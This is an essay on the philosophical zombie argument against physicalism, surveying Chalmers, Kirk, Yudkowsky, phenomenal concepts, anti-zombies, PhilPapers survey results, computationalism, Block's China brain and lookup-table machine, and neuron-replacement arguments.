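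G. F. Stout described a zombie world in 1931, although he did not use the word. He argued that if experience has no effects, human bodies would still have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and debated materialism even if nobody had ever felt anything. He meant this as an objection to that view, because he thought common sense would find it incredible. In 1970, Keith Campbell argued against physicalism using a similar being, an "imitation man" whose brain states match ours exactly but who feels no pain and sees no colours.

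Robert Kirk made zombies central to the debate in two 1974 papers. He argued that physicalists must say that the physical truths entail all the mental ones, and that zombies are a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments he and others used at the time to show that zombies are possible relied on much the same intuitions as the idea itself. Chalmers made zombies famous with *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Kirk himself changed sides, and in *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005) he argued that zombies are not even conceivable.

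Saul Kripke imagined God creating every particle and setting the physical laws running. A physicalist has to say that God's work is then finished, and that pains and colours come with the particles. Anyone who thinks God had more to do believes that a zombie world was possible, since God could have stopped there.

### The argument in four lines

Let P be the complete physical description of our world, including its laws, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that the cook's hand hurts. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, sets out Chalmers's argument in roughly this form:

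```
1. "P and not-Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not-Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not-Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.
```

The argument is valid, and few people dispute line 3. Physicalists need to do more than say that the laws of nature rule out zombies, because most dualists agree that they do. Chalmers himself thinks laws connect brains to experiences, so an atom-for-atom copy of the cook in our world would have a sore hand too. Physicalists need the stronger claim that P could not have been true without Q, whatever the laws of nature had been. Some have tried to weaken this claim by allowing for worlds in which a nonphysical "blocker" stops the brain from producing experience. But if a pain is identical to a brain state, nothing could block the pain and leave the brain state in place.

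If "conceivable" means only that someone can understand the words without noticing a problem, line 1 is obviously true but line 2 is false, because people can conceive of false mathematical claims in the same way. Chalmers therefore needs ideal conceivability, which makes line 2 more plausible but line 1 much harder to establish.

*Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that a contradiction is easy to miss even in a small set of statements. For example, any three of the statements "A", "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then not A" can be true together, but all four cannot. Nobody has ever read a complete physical description of a person, which would contain a vast number of statements. Failing to see a contradiction in the zombie story is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

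Chalmers accepts that his intuition could be mistaken, but he gives reasons to trust it. In one thought experiment, adapted from Block, tiny people take over the work of your brain, each using a mobile phone to send and receive the signals that one neuron used to handle. Functionalists may insist that the resulting system is conscious. Chalmers needs only for this to be an open question, so that we can conceive of the system feeling nothing. If we can conceive of that with tiny people, it is hard to see why we couldn't with neurons doing the same work.

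He also argues from what he calls the absence of analysis. We can deduce that a lake is liquid from the physical facts, because "liquid" means roughly something that flows and takes the shape of its container, and the movements of the molecules explain why the lake does that. Someone who thinks physical facts entail experience in the same way needs a comparable account of what "hurts" means. An analytic computationalist would offer one and reject line 1.

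Two other objections to line 1 concern the person doing the conceiving. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't imagined them in enough detail, and end up imagining beings that don't meet the definition. For instance, they may picture a zombie as a bit flat, although a zombie by definition behaves exactly as we do. Daniel Stoljar thinks that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts. If so, we are conceiving of a being that shares only the physical facts we know about, and the unknown ones might guarantee experience. Stoljar's objection is difficult to rule out, but it doesn't identify any physical fact that would guarantee experience. Chalmers would answer that new physics will presumably describe more structure and more behaviour of particles, and that no amount of this would settle the question of experience.

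### Water, H₂O and the step to possibility

Kripke's account of water looks like a counterexample to line 2. "Water is not H₂O" is ideally conceivable but, if he is right, impossible, and a physicalist can say the same about zombies.

Chalmers replies with *two-dimensional semantics*, a theory on which a sentence has two kinds of truth conditions. For example, two possible worlds might each have a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes. In one the liquid is H₂O, and in the other it has a different chemical make-up, which philosophers call XYZ. Whether a sentence about water is true of either world depends on which one turns out to be ours, because our word "water" refers to whatever fills *our* lakes.

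| The world we turn out to live in | "Water is H₂O", said of the H₂O world | "Water is H₂O", said of the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O world | True | True |
| XYZ world | False | False |

We live in the H₂O world, so "water" refers to H₂O even when we talk about the XYZ world. The lakes there contain something that merely resembles water. The top row gives the *secondary* truth conditions of "water is H₂O". The sentence is true in both boxes, so it is necessary in the secondary sense.

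We find the *primary* truth conditions by treating each world in turn as the one we live in. This means reading the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which gives "true" and then "false". So "water is not H₂O" would be true if the XYZ world turned out to be ours. When we seemed to conceive of water that is not H₂O, we were conceiving of the XYZ world, which is possible, and describing it badly. Chalmers concludes that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible in the primary sense, and that water is no exception.

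If that is right, the conceivability of zombies implies that there is a world that would make "P and not-Q" true if it turned out to be ours. To refute physicalism, however, Chalmers needs zombies to be possible in the secondary sense. That requires a world that really has our physical properties and lacks experience, not just one we would describe that way if we lived there.

The two senses of "water" can pick out different things because something can look and taste like water without being water. Kripke noticed that pain is different, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. If Q has the same truth conditions in both senses for this reason, then the world in question really lacks the experience.

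If the physical terms in P also refer to the same properties in both senses, the zombie world is a physical duplicate of ours without experience, and physicalism is false. But words like "mass" and "charge" may work more like "water". Physics describes mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. If "mass" refers to whatever plays this role in our world, something else could play it in another world. The zombie world would then match ours in structure but not in the underlying properties, and those properties might be what gives us experience.

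A physicalist who denies the final step ends up with this second picture. Chalmers calls it *Russellian monism* after Bertrand Russell, who thought that physics describes only the structure of the world. On this view, the properties underlying mass and charge are either experiences themselves or *protophenomenal* properties, which are not experiences but add up to experiences when organised in the right way. Full physical duplicates of us would then be conscious, and only structural duplicates could be zombies. So even if every step works, the argument establishes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

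Whether this escape saves physicalism is partly a matter of words. It won't satisfy a physicalist who expected the basic properties of matter to have nothing mental about them. Balog finds the view too speculative. It relies on the disputed claim that physics leaves out the inner nature of things, and it has to explain how billions of tiny experiences could combine into one person's headache, which seems at least as hard as explaining how neurons produce one. Philip Goff prefers to argue from ghosts rather than zombies. A ghost, in his sense, is a subject that has experiences but no physical nature, and he thinks the possibility of ghosts would refute physicalism without leaving room for the Russellian view.

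Some critics reject even the step from conceivability to primary possibility. Polcyn, in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?* (2020), argues that a concept of pain and a concept of some microphysical state could be distinct and still refer to the same property in every world that might turn out to be ours. Zombies would then be conceivable because we have two concepts, but no world would contain them. Water is not a precedent for this, because there is a world that matches what we conceive when we imagine that water isn't H2O. Chalmers can fairly ask why experience should be the only exception. Polcyn replies that there is no good reason to think it couldn't be, and physicalists who study concepts of experience have tried to explain why it would be.

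### Experience that does nothing

Kirk's mature argument targets line 1. In a zombie world, every physical event has a physical cause, so the zombie cook lets go of the pan because of her nerves and muscles. If turning zombies into people means adding experience as a nonphysical ingredient, that ingredient would cause nothing, because everything it might have caused already has a physical cause. Anyone who can conceive of zombies should therefore also be able to conceive of people whose experiences affect nothing.

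Those people are supposed to be like us, so they should be able to attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them. Kirk points out that all of this takes processing, in which one change causes another. Inert experiences cannot take part, so the brain has to do all the processing. This processing causes the experiences and matches them in structure, but has no other connection to them.

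He thinks that these connections are far too weak. If the activity in your visual system also produced tiny, perfectly accurate moving pictures on the soles of your feet, you would not be aware of the pictures just because your brain caused them and they matched its activity. If inert experiences are related to us in the same way, we cannot know about them either. The zombie story therefore contradicts itself, because it implies both that people could know about their experiences and that they couldn't.

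Chalmers replies that we are *acquainted* with our experiences. Acquaintance is supposed to be a relation more intimate than any causal one, and we are supposed to have it simply by having the experiences. Someone would need a channel to find out about pictures on her feet, because they are separate from her, but her pain is already part of her mind. This answer seems reasonable for a present pain but less convincing for memory. If yesterday's headache was inert, it left no trace, and today's memory of it comes entirely from yesterday's nerve activity. Chalmers can say that laws of nature ensure that the memory matches the headache. But then we remember our experiences only in the way that someone with a reliable weather forecast knows about the rain, and most people think they know about yesterday's headache more directly than that.

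If Kirk is right, physical zombies are incoherent and Chalmers's argument fails at its first premise. We would still not know which physical processes are experiences, or why. Kirk's conclusion also depends on the claim that nobody can know about a thing that has no effects, which Chalmers rejects. They agree about what the zombie story implies but disagree about whether it amounts to a contradiction.

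Another objection to line 1 resembles the idea that sense and action are two aspects of one thing. Some metaphysicians hold that a property's power to do things is identical with its quality. Alexander Carruth argues that if they are right, we could know by reasoning alone that nothing could have all our powers but lack the qualities of our experience. Henry Taylor replies that Carruth distinguishes physical from experiential properties incorrectly, since physical properties need not all be powers. Also, if every power is a quality, then so is a thermostat's power to switch on the heating, and we would still need a reason to think that our brain's qualities are felt and the thermostat's are not.

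### Why a zombie would say that it is conscious

Yudkowsky begins with a tempting picture that makes zombies easy to imagine, in which consciousness is an inner listener who hears your thoughts. Suppose you open the fridge, find no orange juice, and the words "I'm out of orange juice" run through your head. On this picture, the listener hears those words, and a zombie produces the same words with nobody listening.

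But people also notice themselves listening. You can turn your attention to your own awareness, think "I am aware of my awareness", and then say it aloud. The supposedly passive listener seems to have caused you to speak, so you would expect this kind of talk to stop if the listener disappeared.

Zombies would still talk about consciousness. When a philosopher types that zombies are possible, one can in principle trace the keystrokes back through her muscles, spinal cord and motor cortex to whatever in her brain started the train of thought. Her zombie twin's keystrokes have the same causal history. A hidden outside force can't be what makes zombies talk this way, because it would have to move atoms, and the zombie world would then no longer be a physical duplicate of ours. So whatever makes us say "I am conscious" is also present in the zombie.

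Chalmers had already accepted this. He describes a zombie twin who writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and is wrong about nearly all of it. Since the same physical processes explain what both of them write, Chalmers concludes that consciousness is not needed to explain his own writing either. He calls the situation delightful and disturbing, but not obviously fatal.

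Chalmers replies that his belief that he is having a red experience is justified by his having the experience, not by the experience causing the belief or by a reliable process producing it. His twin's belief has the same causes but lacks this justification, because the twin has no such experience. Chalmers adds that his brain alone might not be justified in the belief, but that if dualism is true, there is more to him than his brain.

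Yudkowsky thinks this splits Chalmers into an inner Chalmers, who knows he is conscious, and an outer, purely physical Chalmers, who writes the books. The outer one would write them whether or not anyone was conscious, so his method is unsound and he is correct only by luck. A theory like this has to posit experience, a separate physical explanation of why people talk about experience, and a lucky match between the two. Yudkowsky considers such a theory less probable than the view that experience is physical, or even than Descartes's view that a soul moves the body.

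The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in a comment on the essay that Yudkowsky had shown that the zombie world is strange but had not found a contradiction in it. He also denied that the match is lucky, since on the dualist's view a law of nature guarantees it. He seems right about the logic, because a contradiction would refute line 1 but an improbable world can still be possible. His appeal to a law is less satisfying, because we can just as easily conceive of a law that produces pain whenever people say "how lovely", and Chalmers has no deeper explanation of why the actual law makes our reports true.

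Chalmers has also objected that arguments like Yudkowsky's refute epiphenomenalism, which he doesn't endorse, rather than the possibility of zombies, which he does. His *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions* (2004) defends the zombie argument against the philosopher John Perry, who also connects it with epiphenomenalism. A Russellian monist can accept structural zombies and still hold that experience has effects in our world, because it underlies the physical properties that move things. Someone like Descartes can hold that experience fills gaps in physical causation, and that in a zombie world the same movements would occur without it. But Descartes's version conflicts with the evidence that physics has no such gaps, and the Russellian version gives up zombies that are full physical duplicates.

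Defenders and critics both stipulate that zombies talk about experience as we do, since zombies are copies of us. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2025) asks the more basic question of whether beings without experience would talk like that anyway. He imagines beings with human abilities but no experience, and does not stipulate what they say about their minds.

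Such beings, he argues, would be able to report some, but not all, of what goes on in their heads. Like us, they would read PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME and report only one "the". If someone shows one of them a rose and asks how it knows that the rose is red, it can't talk about light-sensitive pigments, because it may never have heard of them. It also can't say that its mouth just moved, because it can tell speaking from a spasm, as people can. It has to say that it received some visual information and judged from this that the rose was red.

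The being could use the information to draw the rose, including the bend in the stem, so the information must be something like a two-dimensional picture rather than a sentence. The colours in the picture can't be numbers, because you can recognise a rose at a glance, but you couldn't say what a grid of numerical colour codes showed if you saw it for a tenth of a second. So the being would have to report that each point simply strikes it as having a certain colour, and that it can't break this down. Alexander asks how this differs from our talk about the mysterious redness of red.

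Alexander is unsure what follows from this argument. It helps epiphenomenalists, because it suggests that people would speak of experience even if experience caused nothing. But it worsens the coincidence that troubles Yudkowsky, since we would talk about experience whether or not we had it, and would also happen to be right. It is most useful to illusionists, who think that experience as philosophers describe it does not exist and that only our conviction that it does needs explaining. Alexander finds this hard to accept, because there so plainly seems to be someone having the experience.

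The last step of his derivation is also weaker than the others. A being that can't inspect how its brain encodes colour would call colours simple and hard to describe. Insisting that no physical account could ever explain them is a further step, which many people with normal colour vision never take. Still, the earlier steps show that at least some of our puzzling talk about experience would arise in any system with limited access to its own workings. That weakens the inference from the fact that people talk about experience to the conclusion that it must be something more than those workings.

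### Concepts that contain what they refer to

Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable and reject line 2. All the critics Chalmers answers in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* (1999) take this position. But a physicalist who stops there risks making experience look like an arbitrary exception to a rule that works for water. The *phenomenal concept strategy* tries to explain the exception by looking at how we think about experience.

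David Papineau compares these thoughts to quotation. When I write "cat" in quotation marks, the quotation contains the word it refers to. Papineau suggests that when you think "*this* feeling" about a pain, the pain itself, or a faint copy of it, is part of the thought. A thought about nerve activity seems to leave the feeling out because it contains no pain. But it leaves the feeling out only in the sense of not *using* it, and may still refer to it, just as a description of a loud noise can be accurate without being loud.

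Balog defends a similar account. When you apply the concept of pain to a pain you are having now, the pain is part of the thought, and this makes the thought refer to pain. A thought about water, by contrast, doesn't need to contain water. The thought about pain therefore reveals what the pain is like without describing it in terms of causes, behaviour or nerves. Because the concept contains no such description, no reasoning from physical descriptions could lead to it, so zombies would be conceivable even if every pain were a brain state.

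On this account, a physicalist could accept that conceivability is a guide to possibility for every subject except experience. Balog adds that the account is equally compatible with dualism, since a dualist can also believe that experiences are parts of our thoughts about them. If the strategy works, it shows that the conceivability of zombies is no evidence against physicalism, but it doesn't show that physicalism is true.

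Chalmers (2007) answers with a dilemma. Let C be whatever feature of our minds is supposed to explain why experience puzzles us, such as our having thoughts that contain experiences. If we can conceive of beings with all our physical properties but without C, then C is as hard to explain physically as experience was. If we can't, then zombies have C too. But Chalmers thinks that zombies differ from us in what they know, since we know what pain is like and they only say they do. So C can't explain our knowledge of experience, because zombies have C without having that knowledge.

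A physicalist can reply that "our situation" can be described in two ways. The first description includes only that we call colours indescribable, find zombies conceivable and can't derive one set of concepts from another. All of this is also true of zombies, and C explains it in them as it does in us. The second description includes our knowledge of what pain *feels like*. It already refers to experience, so the strategy predicts that nobody could derive it from physical facts. On this reply, Chalmers has only found the original gap again.

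Chalmers would say that the neutral description leaves out what needed explaining. Joseph Levine makes a related objection to Balog's account. A pain may be physically part of a thought, but it doesn't follow that the thinker grasps it. Blood is physically present in the brain without anyone being aware of it. This seems the most serious problem for the strategy, which explains well why our concepts don't connect with each other, but much less well why one of them should bring the feeling with it.

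### Anti-zombies and other mirrors

In *The Anti-Zombie Argument* (2007), Keith Frankish tries to neutralise the zombie argument by running it in reverse. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no nonphysical properties but is still conscious.

| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivability | Zombies are conceivable | Anti-zombies are conceivable |
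| Link | What is conceivable is possible | What is conceivable is possible |
| Result | Zombies are possible, so experience is not physical | Anti-zombies are possible, so experience is physical |

Both conclusions can't be true, because if physical facts alone make an anti-zombie conscious, the same facts would make its zombie twin conscious, and it would not be a zombie. Anyone who finds both beings equally conceivable has to stop inferring possibility from conceivability. Richard Brown (2010) instead argues that if anti-zombies are conceivable, zombies are not, and that which of them is *ideally* conceivable depends on the nature of experience. If he is right, we have to settle that before we can say who is conceiving of something coherent.

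Chalmers's most promising reply is that anti-zombies aren't conceivable in the required way. Conceiving of a zombie means imagining a body without experience. Conceiving of an anti-zombie means conceiving of the physical facts being *sufficient* for experience, not just imagining a body with experience, which a dualist can also do. It is hard to say what conceiving of that sufficiency would involve. Balog, who thinks zombies and anti-zombies may well be equally conceivable, objects that a dualist can't use the possibility of zombies to prove that anti-zombies are inconceivable, because a physicalist could likewise use the possibility of anti-zombies to prove that zombies are inconceivable.

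She concludes that the dispute is a stalemate, because each side can answer the other by its own standards. Both sides also expect brain scans to show the same correlations between brain activity and experience. She suggests, surprisingly, that physicalism and dualism are both true, because they describe one reality with different notions of property, law and possibility. This is harder to believe because the two sides disagree about more than words. They disagree about whether Kripke's God, after creating the physical world, had more work to do to create consciousness.

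Baysan and Wildman, in *Physicalism or Anti-Physicalism*, accept that zombies and anti-zombies are both conceivable and that conceivability implies possibility, but they question what follows. They suggest that there could be two kinds of consciousness, physical and nonphysical, and that either is enough to make a creature conscious. A possible creature with nonphysical consciousness could then have a zombie twin even if our own consciousness is physical, so the zombie would show only that some possible experience is nonphysical. The anti-zombie argument has a similar weakness on Frankish's definition, which rules out extra nonphysical properties but allows extra physical ones. An anti-zombie might be conscious because of a physical property that the original person lacks.

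This neatly lets each side respect the other's intuitions, but it is less clear how it helps a physicalist answer the version of the argument that begins with P. That version is about *our* physical facts and *our* experiences. If those facts could have existed without those experiences, physicalism is false about us, however many kinds of consciousness there might be.

Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng (2017) claim that every conceivability argument has a mirror image with the opposite conclusion, and that any reason for rejecting the mirror undermines the original. For zombies, one could build a mirror as follows, with □ meaning "necessarily" and ◇ meaning "possibly":

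```
1. It is conceivable that □(if P, then Q).
2. So ◇□(if P, then Q).
3. So □(if P, then Q).
4. So zombies are impossible.
```

The move from the second line to the third is valid in S5, the system of modal logic that most philosophers use for metaphysical possibility. In S5, what is possible doesn't vary from one world to another, so whatever could have been necessary is necessary. One version of the ontological argument makes the same move, from the claim that a necessary God is possible to the claim that God exists. An atheist will probably reply that nobody can establish that a necessary being is possible by conceiving of one. A defender of zombies can say the same about line 1 of the mirror. Campbell and his colleagues think that a defender who says this isn't entitled to treat conceiving of zombies as proof that they are possible.

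If the mirror argument succeeds, it rules out one kind of philosophical argument but refutes neither physicalism nor dualism. Its success depends on whether conceiving of a necessity is the same sort of achievement as conceiving of a situation. There is some reason to doubt that it is, since a person can imagine a lake, but it isn't obvious that she can imagine that the lake *has* to be there.

The physicist Sean Carroll uses zombies to argue *for* physicalism without making any claim about what is conceivable. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), he argues that dualists face a dilemma. If nonphysical experience affects behaviour, the particles in our brains must sometimes disobey the known laws of physics, which experiments have tested extremely well at the energies found in brains. If it has no effect, a world without it would contain zombies who behave exactly as we do and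 sincerely insist that they are conscious. Nonphysical experience would then explain nothing anyone has ever said or done, so Carroll sees no reason to believe in it.

If Carroll's argument works, it shows that nonphysical experience is a hypothesis that explains nothing about behaviour, but not that zombies are inconceivable. A dualist can reply that we know about experience from having it, so nobody introduced it as a hypothesis to explain behaviour. But by Carroll's reasoning the zombie would give the same reply, so the question is again whether acquaintance with experience, as Chalmers describes it, is enough to distinguish the dualist from the zombie.

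### How many philosophers accept each step

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,600 philosophers from around the world who publish in English answered a question about zombies. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, they could call zombies inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible.

| Answer accepted or leaned towards | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
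| Inconceivable | 264 | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 588 | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 393 | 24.4% |
| Other | 362 | 22.5% |

About 61% therefore accept that zombies are conceivable, but only two in five of those say that they are also possible. Far more philosophers reject Chalmers's step from conceivability to possibility than reject his first premise, that zombies are conceivable. In the same survey, 32% rejected physicalism about the mind, more than the share who think that zombies are possible, so some opponents of physicalism must have other reasons for rejecting it or have chosen "other" on zombies.

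Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and the question was ambiguous about which kind of conceivability it meant. Someone who found zombies conceivable at first glance and someone who thought an ideal reasoner would find no contradiction could have given the same answer. The 2009 survey covered a narrower group of departments, so its figures aren't strictly comparable, but the three main answers had the same order of popularity.

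*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a more recent survey, in which laypeople answered the same questions about consciousness and about digestion. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. None of the questions were about zombies, but the answers suggest that philosophers aren't the only people who feel that experience is something extra.

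In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma tested whether people judge physical copies of people differently when the copies are called "zombies" rather than "duplicates". Their judgements differed in the direction one would expect if the word "zombie" still made them think of the vacant creatures in films. This is a reason to distrust how easily newcomers imagine a zombie. It matters less to Chalmers's argument, which he can state in terms of P and Q without using the word.

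## Does computationalism rule zombies out?

Computationalists seem to have a quick way to dismiss zombies. If the right computational organisation is sufficient for experience, a being with the cook's organisation has experience, so a zombie with her organisation would both have experience and lack it. But this contradiction is between two separate claims:

```
Computationalism: everything with organisation O has experience.
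Zombie claim:     something with organisation O has no experience.
```

Computationalism and the zombie claim can't both be true, but each could be coherent on its own. "The last train has left" contradicts "the last train is still at the platform", yet both sentences make sense. The zombie claim would be incoherent only if reasoning alone could show that organisation O always brings experience. If people have to discover this empirically, a zombie is like water without hydrogen, which makes sense as an idea but doesn't exist.

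The contradiction also doesn't show which claim to give up. Someone with good grounds for believing in a zombie with organisation O can conclude that computationalism is false. Someone who thinks merely that such a zombie *could have* existed contradicts computationalism only if the computationalist claims that organisation brings experience in every possible world, not just ours.

### Nine verdicts

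The three versions of computationalism differ in strength, so they exclude zombies in different ways. Each cell below gives what follows if the version at the top of its column is true. The bottom row covers only input-output zombies that don't share a person's organisation, such as a lookup table.

| Zombie | Analytic | Identity | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Ideally conceivable: no. Metaphysically possible: no. Possible under actual laws: no | Conceivable: yes. Possible: no. Under actual laws: no | Conceivable: yes. Possible: yes. Under actual laws: no |
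| Functional | No, no, no | Yes, no, no | Yes, yes, no |
| Input-output, with a different organisation | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes |

On the analytic version, a functional zombie is in pain by definition, because it has the whole organisation and therefore a state with the role of pain. Such a zombie is contradictory, and so impossible under any laws of nature, though the contradiction may take some work to find, like the one in the idea that pi is a fraction. The argument against a physical zombie needs one more step. Someone who knew every physical fact about the cook, including the laws, could work out how each part of her brain would respond to each input, and so which organisation she has. Some philosophers dispute that the physical facts settle this, but if the facts do settle it, a physical zombie is also contradictory and therefore impossible.

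Identity computationalism needs Kripke's account of identity. In lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke argued that true identities between names are necessary, even when people had to discover them. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. Ancient astronomers could not have worked this out by thinking about the names. Still, it could not have been otherwise, as a short proof shows:

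```
1. Necessarily, Hesperus is Hesperus.
2. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, whatever is true of one is true of the other.
3. Being necessarily identical with Hesperus is true of Hesperus.
4. So if Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is necessarily Phosphorus.
```

The proof works because a name keeps referring to the same thing when we talk about other possible worlds. Kripke called such words *rigid designators*. Most descriptions are not rigid. "The brightest planet in the evening sky" refers to Venus, but it would have referred to Jupiter if Venus had been small and dark.

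If "pain" and the name of some computation are both rigid and refer to the same thing, pain is that computation in every possible world. A functional zombie would then be impossible, because it would have to carry out the computation without carrying it out. So would a physical zombie, which has the same organisation. But both remain ideally conceivable, because nobody could discover the identity by reasoning alone.

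This combination is harder to defend than it looks. We can't explain why zombies seem possible in the way we explain why water that isn't H₂O seems possible, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke used this difference between pain and water to argue against theories that identify pain with a physical state. An identity computationalist therefore needs another explanation, such as Papineau and Balog's, which appeals to concepts that contain experiences.

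On the law version, the law that ties experience to organisation could presumably have been different, so both kinds of zombie are possible. A physical zombie shares all our *physical* laws, but a law connecting organisation with experience isn't one of them, so a world could lack it and still match ours physically. In our world the law holds, and neither zombie can exist here. (Some philosophers think that laws of nature hold in every possible world. They would change "possible" to "no" in these two cells.)

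Computationalism doesn't rule out the input-output zombie in the bottom row. A lookup table gives the cook's answers without her organisation, so the claim that her organisation is sufficient for experience doesn't apply to it. On the identity version, a table that doesn't carry out the relevant computation can't have the experience, so it would be a zombie if it existed. The law version leaves open whether other laws also give lookup tables experience. These verdicts change only for someone who thinks that giving the right responses is enough for experience. If that were true by definition, an input-output zombie would be as contradictory as the other two.

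Computationalism about *cognition* alone doesn't fill in any of the cells, because a believer in zombies can accept all of it.

### A nation organised as a brain

So far the question has been what would follow if computationalism were true. The best-known case against it comes from *The China Brain*, an extract from Block (1978), the paper with the particle-sized ships. Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. They watch a bank of lights connected to the sense organs and press buttons connected to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state of the system. Each man carries out only one line of a machine table. For instance, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. The calm-or-wary machine would need four such men, and a machine with your organisation would need a great many.

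Block then gives the job to the roughly one billion people of China. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the card where everyone can see it, and the artificial body is in radio contact with them. For an hour, the nation has the same functional organisation as you. Block thinks we should doubt whether this system feels anything, even if it winces and complains of a headache. He calls this the absent qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience.

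The practical objections don't matter much. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that there are too few people in China, that they would be too slow and would get bored, and that nobody has the program. The story is still intelligible, and if the nation has no mental states like ours, almost every kind of functionalism is false. Block adds that speed should not matter in principle, because we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only through time-lapse films.

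According to Sayan (1987) in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that an adequate description of the mind's complexity would need at least 10^30,000,000 little people, a crowd beyond anyone's comprehension. A table easily reaches this size if it needs a separate line for every overall pattern. A hundred million cells that are each on or off have 2^100,000,000 patterns, or about 10^30,000,000. But this depends on Block's choice of a machine with one undivided state. If each person stands in for one neuron, about 86 billion people are enough, and their organisation is closer to the brain's. The Churchlands' number is therefore a good objection to Block's table, but a much weaker one to the idea of a nation acting as a brain.

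It is also strange that a brain should feel anything, so perhaps the strangeness of a nation feeling pain is weak evidence against it. Block answers that we know brains can support experience because we have both, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. He also points out that the crowd was organised to imitate us, which already explains its winces well. This removes one reason to believe that the nation feels pain, but it doesn't show that the nation feels none. If a crowd fell into the same organisation by accident, imitation would no longer explain the winces, but it is hard to see why the accident should affect whether the crowd felt pain.

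Block thinks that functionalism has a bizarre consequence and that nobody has given an independent reason to accept it, so functionalists have the burden of proof. He admits that such a reason could undermine his argument, and he does not claim to have proved that the nation feels nothing.

### A machine with every answer on tape

The nation is a candidate for a functional zombie because it shares your organisation. Block's other machine gives the right answers but has almost no organisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people responds sensibly throughout. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers answer as an imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second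 sentence. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

Nobody could build the machine, because it would be too large. If an hour's conversation has 3,600 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^14,400 possible strings of words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still vastly outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The table of verdicts lists the machine as possible in the sense that it could exist if there were room for it, and its size gives no reason to think it would then have experiences.

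Block extends the machine from typing to everything a person does. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many series of them in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. It would be odd to deny the Martians intelligence just because their eyes work this way, so a being with finite senses can be intelligent. A robot could therefore respond as an intelligent being would in every situation, taking every response from a list.

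Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the games comes from the grandmasters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, the machine doesn't quite match a person's responses, so it isn't an input-output zombie either.

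Block argued that the machine lacks intelligence, but a machine without thoughts might conceivably still feel something. Still, this one runs the same kind of search whether the next line on the tape is "I'm in agony" or "I'm very well, dear", so it would be surprising if it had the experiences its sentences describe. The lookup table is strong evidence against the view that responses alone are enough for experience. Computationalism doesn't imply that the table feels anything, so the example is no evidence against it.

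### Replacing the neurons one by one

Chalmers tries to supply the independent reason that Block said was missing. He argues for what he calls the principle of organisational invariance, that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. His first argument supposes that this is false and follows a patient through surgery:

1. Suppose that a functional zombie could exist under the actual laws. Call it Robot. It has Chalmers's organisation in silicon chips, and it feels nothing.
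2. A surgeon replaces Chalmers's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, so his organisation never changes. By the end, he is a copy of Robot.
3. He had experiences at the beginning and has none at the end, so they either vanished at a single step or faded.
4. If they vanished at a single step, one neuron made the difference between rich experience and none. By dividing the step further, we could put it down to a few molecules. No known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
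5. If they faded, then somewhere in the middle was a person with faint experiences who believed that they were vivid.
6. That is also implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He reasons perfectly well and is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, the person's responses fade too, but Joe's stay as sharp as ever.

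John Searle had imagined that as the chips replace your neurons, you find that you are going blind and want to shout it out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. You would be right about your experience but unable to say so. Chalmers answers that your horror would have to correspond to something in your head. He argues that the remaining neurons cannot account for it, because they are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle does not suggest that the chips produce it.

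Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a mistake as large as Joe's. Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs, but not with Joe, who has the same organisation as a healthy person. So Chalmers needs to claim only that a conscious being who reasons normally can't be so wrong about its experience.

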